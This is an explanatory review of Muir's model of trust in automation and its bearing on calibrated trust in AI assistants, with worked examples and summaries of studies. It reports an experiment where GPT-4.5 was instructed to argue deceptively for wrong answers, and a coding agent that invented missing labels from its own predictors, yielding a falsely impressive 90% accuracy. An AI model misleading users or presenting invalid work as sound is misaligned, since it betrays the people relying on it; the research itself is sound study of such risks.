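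Gao and Lee later turned the comparison into a formula, also described by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, in which the preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. At every step, trust and self-confidence each move only part of the way towards the latest evidence. Suppose an operator's trust is 80 and her self-confidence stays at 60, and she then learns that the controller deserves a trust of only 30. If trust closes a fifth of the gap at each step, it falls to 70, then 62, then 55.6. She leaves the controller on for two more steps and takes over at the third, when her trust drops below her self-confidence. She would seem slow to an observer who looked only at the controller's quality, and her trust alone would not be enough to predict when she would switch.

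Jieun Lee's study of engineering students gives Muir's model some support. When an operator's trust in the pump exceeded their self-confidence, the pump was on automatic 31% of the time, compared with 25% when self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it is small and comes from only ten people.

These findings are consistent with Muir's claim that trust guides the use of automation. Her prediction is incomplete, though, because the same level of trust can lead people to choose either automatic or manual control. The findings also give another reason why students new to a difficult plant might leave the pump on automatic.

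### Signallers at work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people running simulations for a few hours. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied experienced railway signallers in Britain who used automation that had been in service for decades. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. The signallers watch it and step in when they think it is about to make a poor choice.

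The researchers observed signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each and recorded when they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. They compared these activities with the signallers' answers to a questionnaire on nine aspects of trust, including competence, predictability, dependability and faith. Signallers behaved quite differently even under very similar workstation conditions, and some aspects of trust differed between those who intervened a lot and those who intervened little.

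Understanding of the automation was the strongest aspect of trust, ahead of the reliability and competence that laboratory studies had emphasised. One likely reason is that a railway would not keep a signalling system that often failed. If all signallers consider the automation competent, its competence can't explain why some trust it more than others. Muir and Moray, by contrast, had varied competence by adding faults to the pump.

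The signallers also particularly needed to understand the automation, because it does not show which route it will set next, and they have to predict this to intervene in time. This understanding is close to what Lee and See call process, and Muir and Moray's questionnaire had no question about it. Signallers rarely turn the automation off altogether. They can block it on one stretch of track, or set a single route before it does, and leave it running everywhere else. Their reliance on it therefore consists of many small decisions, unlike the choice between automatic and manual control of Muir's pump.

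## How does the model bear on calibrated trust in AI systems?

Muir's 1987 paper was about decision aids, programs that advise a person who then makes the decision. An AI assistant is more like a decision aid than a pump. Muir wanted people's trust in such programs to be calibrated, meaning high when the program deserved it and low when it didn't.

### Muir's advice to designers

*Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) lists four recommendations from Muir's 1987 paper. Designers should help users perceive how trustworthy a decision aid is by training them in how it works and making its decisions easier to follow. They should adjust the standard users judge it by, by telling them how reliable it is and what its limits are. They should let the user decide how to divide the work. They should also find and correct users' mistaken beliefs about the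 aid.

In the milk plant, a designer could follow the first recommendation by putting the vat level beside the flow reading, so that operators can tell a bad pump from a bad display. To follow the second, the designer might warn operators that the flow varies harmlessly by half a litre a second. The manual switch satisfies the third recommendation.

Muir's table of expectations is useful for the last recommendation. An operator who thinks the pump is inaccurate needs to see its record. One who thinks it prioritizes output over safe milk needs to know what its makers built it to do, and a perfect record of hitting flow targets will not reassure him. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as recalibrating the poorly adjusted dimensions of trust through repeated rounds of design and evaluation.

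Experience in air traffic control offers some support for telling people about a machine's limits. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 review by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, discusses an alarm that warns controllers when aircraft are about to come too close. Controllers came to accept and rely on the alarm despite its known reliability problems. EUROCONTROL concluded that controllers will trust imperfect automation if they understand its limitations and can see the benefit of using it. This conclusion came from surveys and field experience, and nobody had tested it by varying what the controllers knew.

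In 1994 Muir also advised managers to introduce a new system carefully and keep early errors to a minimum, because distrust is hard to reverse. This makes sense for a machine that deserves trust, but a launch that hides a weak machine's errors would produce overtrust.

### Overtrust, distrust and resolution

Lee and See drew calibration as a diagram. The horizontal axis shows what the automation can do, the vertical axis shows how much a person trusts it, and a diagonal line marks where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead people to use a machine when they shouldn't, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead them to give up a machine that would have helped.

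The diagonal, where trust equals ability, only makes sense if both are measured on the same scale. A mark 70 millimetres along a questionnaire line does not mean that the person expects the pump to work 70% of the time. Asking people how often they expect the machine to be right avoids this problem, but it reduces trust to an expectation of competence.

Lee and See also described how trust should respond when ability varies. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If one controller succeeds 50% of the time and another 95%, but an operator rates their trust in the two at 70 and 75, that trust has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how much trust differs between the parts or modes of a machine. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in ability over time or between situations. Muir and Moray's operators had fairly good functional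 specificity, since their distrust of the pump did not extend to the valve.

An invented example shows why calibration alone is not enough. An AI assistant is right on 95% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones, and 90% of requests are routine. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. A user has worked out this figure and expects it everywhere. Over 1,000 requests:

| Requests | Number | Accuracy | User expects | Mismatch | Wrong answers |
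|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 95% | 91.5% | 3.5 points too low | 45 |
| Unusual | 100 | 60% | 91.5% | 31.5 points too high | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 91.5% | 91.5% | None | 85 |

On average, the user's trust exactly matches the assistant's reliability, but she badly overtrusts it on unusual requests, which make up a tenth of the work and produce nearly half the errors. If she has time to check 100 answers, she will find 40 mistakes by checking only unusual requests, compared with about eight or nine by choosing answers at random.

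Suppose she would get 80% right on either kind of request without help. Her best policy is to accept the routine answers and do the unusual work herself, which gives 935 right answers instead of 915. But she thinks the assistant is better than she is at both kinds of request, so she never takes over. Her calibration also depends on the mix of requests. If she moves to a job where half of them are unusual, the same assistant will be right only 77.5% of the time.

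### From decision aids to AI

The link between Muir's work and AI research is well documented. EUROCONTROL's review traces experimental work on trust in machines to Moray's group in Toronto, and in particular to Muir's doctoral studies. It also adapts Madsen and Gregor's 2000 definition of trust in "an artificially intelligent decision aid" as the extent to which a user is confident in the aid's advice and willing to act on it. This definition combines an attitude and a readiness to rely on the machine in one measure, whereas Muir and Moray had measured trust and use separately.

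*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) begins its account of calibrated trust with Muir's 1987 paper, then turns to Lee and Moray. It also describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, who found that information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study with 192 participants, extended Lee and See's account to language models that produce convincing falsehoods.

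Researchers also built questionnaires to measure trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) laid the groundwork for a general scale of trust in automation in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Newer questionnaires cover AI more specifically. The Trust in AI Scale, described in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), includes ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance. Beltrão and colleagues use the Human-Computer Trust Scale, whose nine questions cover competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance (the belief that laws, contracts or physical safeguards protect the user).

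Like Muir's model, these scales treat trust as having several bases. They all include competence or ability. Benevolence, the perception that a technology acts in the user's interest, is close to Barber's notion of responsibility. But the categories often come from a 1995 theory of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, so the resemblance to Muir's model partly reflects a shared interest in trust between people.

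Later work has mostly dropped persistence. Lee and See classified it under process, which changed it from an expectation about the world to one about how a machine works, and the newer scales have no category for the natural or moral order. Later work has also dropped the fixed sequence. Ingram describes an influential 2015 model by Hoff and Bashir in which trust depends jointly on a person's general disposition, the current situation and what the person has learned, partly from a system's reputation.

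Questionnaires alone can't measure calibration. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 938 people after they watched short videos about facial recognition for either policing or payments. They suggest that moderate to high trust is generally the right target and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust, but they also say that scores need interpreting in context. Complete trust is reasonable for a pocket calculator, while even moderate trust is too much for a system that is usually wrong. To identify overtrust, researchers also have to measure what the system can do.

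### Explanations and confidence displays

Much AI research in effect tests Muir's first recommendation, that designers should make a machine's trustworthiness easier to see. Ingram, for example, showed people an image classifier's confidence in its answers and, in a second experiment, which parts of a picture had most influenced it. People said they understood the classifier better when they could see the influential parts, but the results for trust were inconclusive.

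*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier findings that showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the model. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration.

Better-calibrated trust can easily fail to improve decisions, because the user also needs a better alternative to following the machine. If a display correctly shows that an answer has only a 60% chance of being right, and the user would be right 55% of the time on her own, she should still accept the answer.

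Explanations can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving decisions, and others in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. A likely reason is that people who cannot assess an explanation may take its mere presence as a sign that the system is capable, as Liao and Sundar (2022) warn in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*.

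Showing more of the process doesn't necessarily solve this. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who could see the steps in a language model's work became more critical of it, but they were also overloaded, and person and model together performed no better.

### Experiments with language models

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust to an assistant's record. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered those again. In the first four discussions, the researchers had the model argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

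Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth discussion:

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
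| 3, conversations | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The third experiment had 420 students, some of whom saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. It was the best test of feedback because the researchers assigned it at random. It was also harder for the assistant, since the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. Students who got feedback adjusted a good deal after only four discussions, while those who got none did not adjust at all.

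The study's title refers to trust, but whether students adopted an assistant's answer is a measure of reliance. Jones and colleagues also surveyed students' attitudes at the end. With feedback, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 for the always-wrong assistant and 4.1 for the always-right one. Without feedback, students followed both assistants equally readily, even though they noticed that the always-wrong one made more errors, rating their frequency at 4.0 against 3.0 for the other.

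The 67% figure does not by itself show that the students trusted the assistant too much. They had seen it get four answers out of four right, so they had good reason to trust it, but this time it was arguing for a falsehood and their trust misled them. The same problem affects studies that define overreliance as accepting wrong answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), for instance, planted misinformation in a model's responses and measured how much of it reached users' final work. Moray pointed out in 1999 that even someone who monitors a reliable machine optimally will miss some faults, so accepting an error is not enough to show that a user trusted the machine too much.

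Unlike the milk plant, the experiments also included a capable machine working towards the wrong end. GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked to, but the researchers had told it to mislead. Students who received feedback noticed the errors, but rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In Muir's terms, they could see that something was wrong but couldn't tell whether competence or responsibility had failed, which a record of right and wrong answers may not show.

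In the first two experiments, reliance was high from the start. Students who disagreed with the assistant in their first discussion adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% of the time when it was false. This fits the evidence that people can trust a machine before it has a record of predictable behaviour, although the students may have been responding to the arguments as well as to the assistant.

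All of this evidence comes from psychology undergraduates having five short conversations. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic job. Twenty professionals at a large technology company spent 30 minutes on a data-science hiring task with a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left.

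Without guidance, the agent tended to invent the missing information from the same variables it then used for prediction. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then use the number of meetings to predict leaving. The resulting model would look about 90% accurate without being able to predict who actually leaves. This fault appeared in the work of 11 of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model.

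Ma and colleagues surveyed participants' trust before the task and used recordings to rate how much each person delegated. Participants who reported more trust were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. How much people said they would delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who actually delegated more finished more of the task, but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions.

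The researchers did not assign trust at random, and the more trusting participants also tended to have more expertise. They could grade validity for only 17 people, so they would usually have missed a moderate link between trust and good work. The study does show how far confidence can diverge from quality when a professional has half an hour to judge an agent's work.

### Errors, explanations and new versions

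No one has tested Muir's model directly against the features that most distinguish current AI from a pump, so what follows is inference.

Unpredictability probably lowers trust only when people can see it. The milk plant operators, who could watch the flow reading and the vat, trusted a pump less when its errors were random, and practice did not help them. A language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded, so its errors can look random to the user even when they have a cause. The analogy suggests that people would trust it less if they noticed these errors, but a wrong answer can read just as well as a right one. Without feedback, Jones's students followed an assistant that was right half the time about as often as one that was always right.

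Sensitivity to wording also makes specificity harder. The user in the invented example could do better by treating unusual requests differently, but only if she can recognise them. A request that seems routine to her may be unusual for the model.

An AI system's explanations are an unreliable basis for trust that depends on understanding how the system works. Railway signallers who understand their automation can predict which route it will set. A language model's account of its reasoning is also model output, and may not describe what produced the answer. A user can read it and feel that she understands the model without getting any better at predicting it. The 90% accuracy score in Ma's study was similarly misleading because the fault in the analysis also produced the score. Milk plant operators could check a suspect reading against the vat. Someone working with an AI agent needs an equally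 independent check, such as testing the model on new data or opening the source it cites.

Developers also replace their models every few months, and OpenAI has already deprecated the one that Jones and colleagues tested. Muir's formula rests on the assumption that the machine will stay the same. A new version may be better overall but fail at something the old one could do, so trust carried over from the old version can be too low for some requests and too high for others.

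The user in the invented example can learn only a little about the assistant before it changes. Suppose she makes ten requests a week, one of them unusual, and a new version arrives after 13 weeks. Even if she finds out whether every answer was right, she has 130 results, of which about 119 are correct. That gives a fairly precise estimate of overall accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 95%. But only 13 of the results are for unusual requests. With eight of them correct, the interval is about 36% to 82%, which is too wide for her to tell whether the assistant is better at them than she is. The developer could help by publishing accuracy for each kind of request with every release, which would apply Muir's second recommendation to AI.
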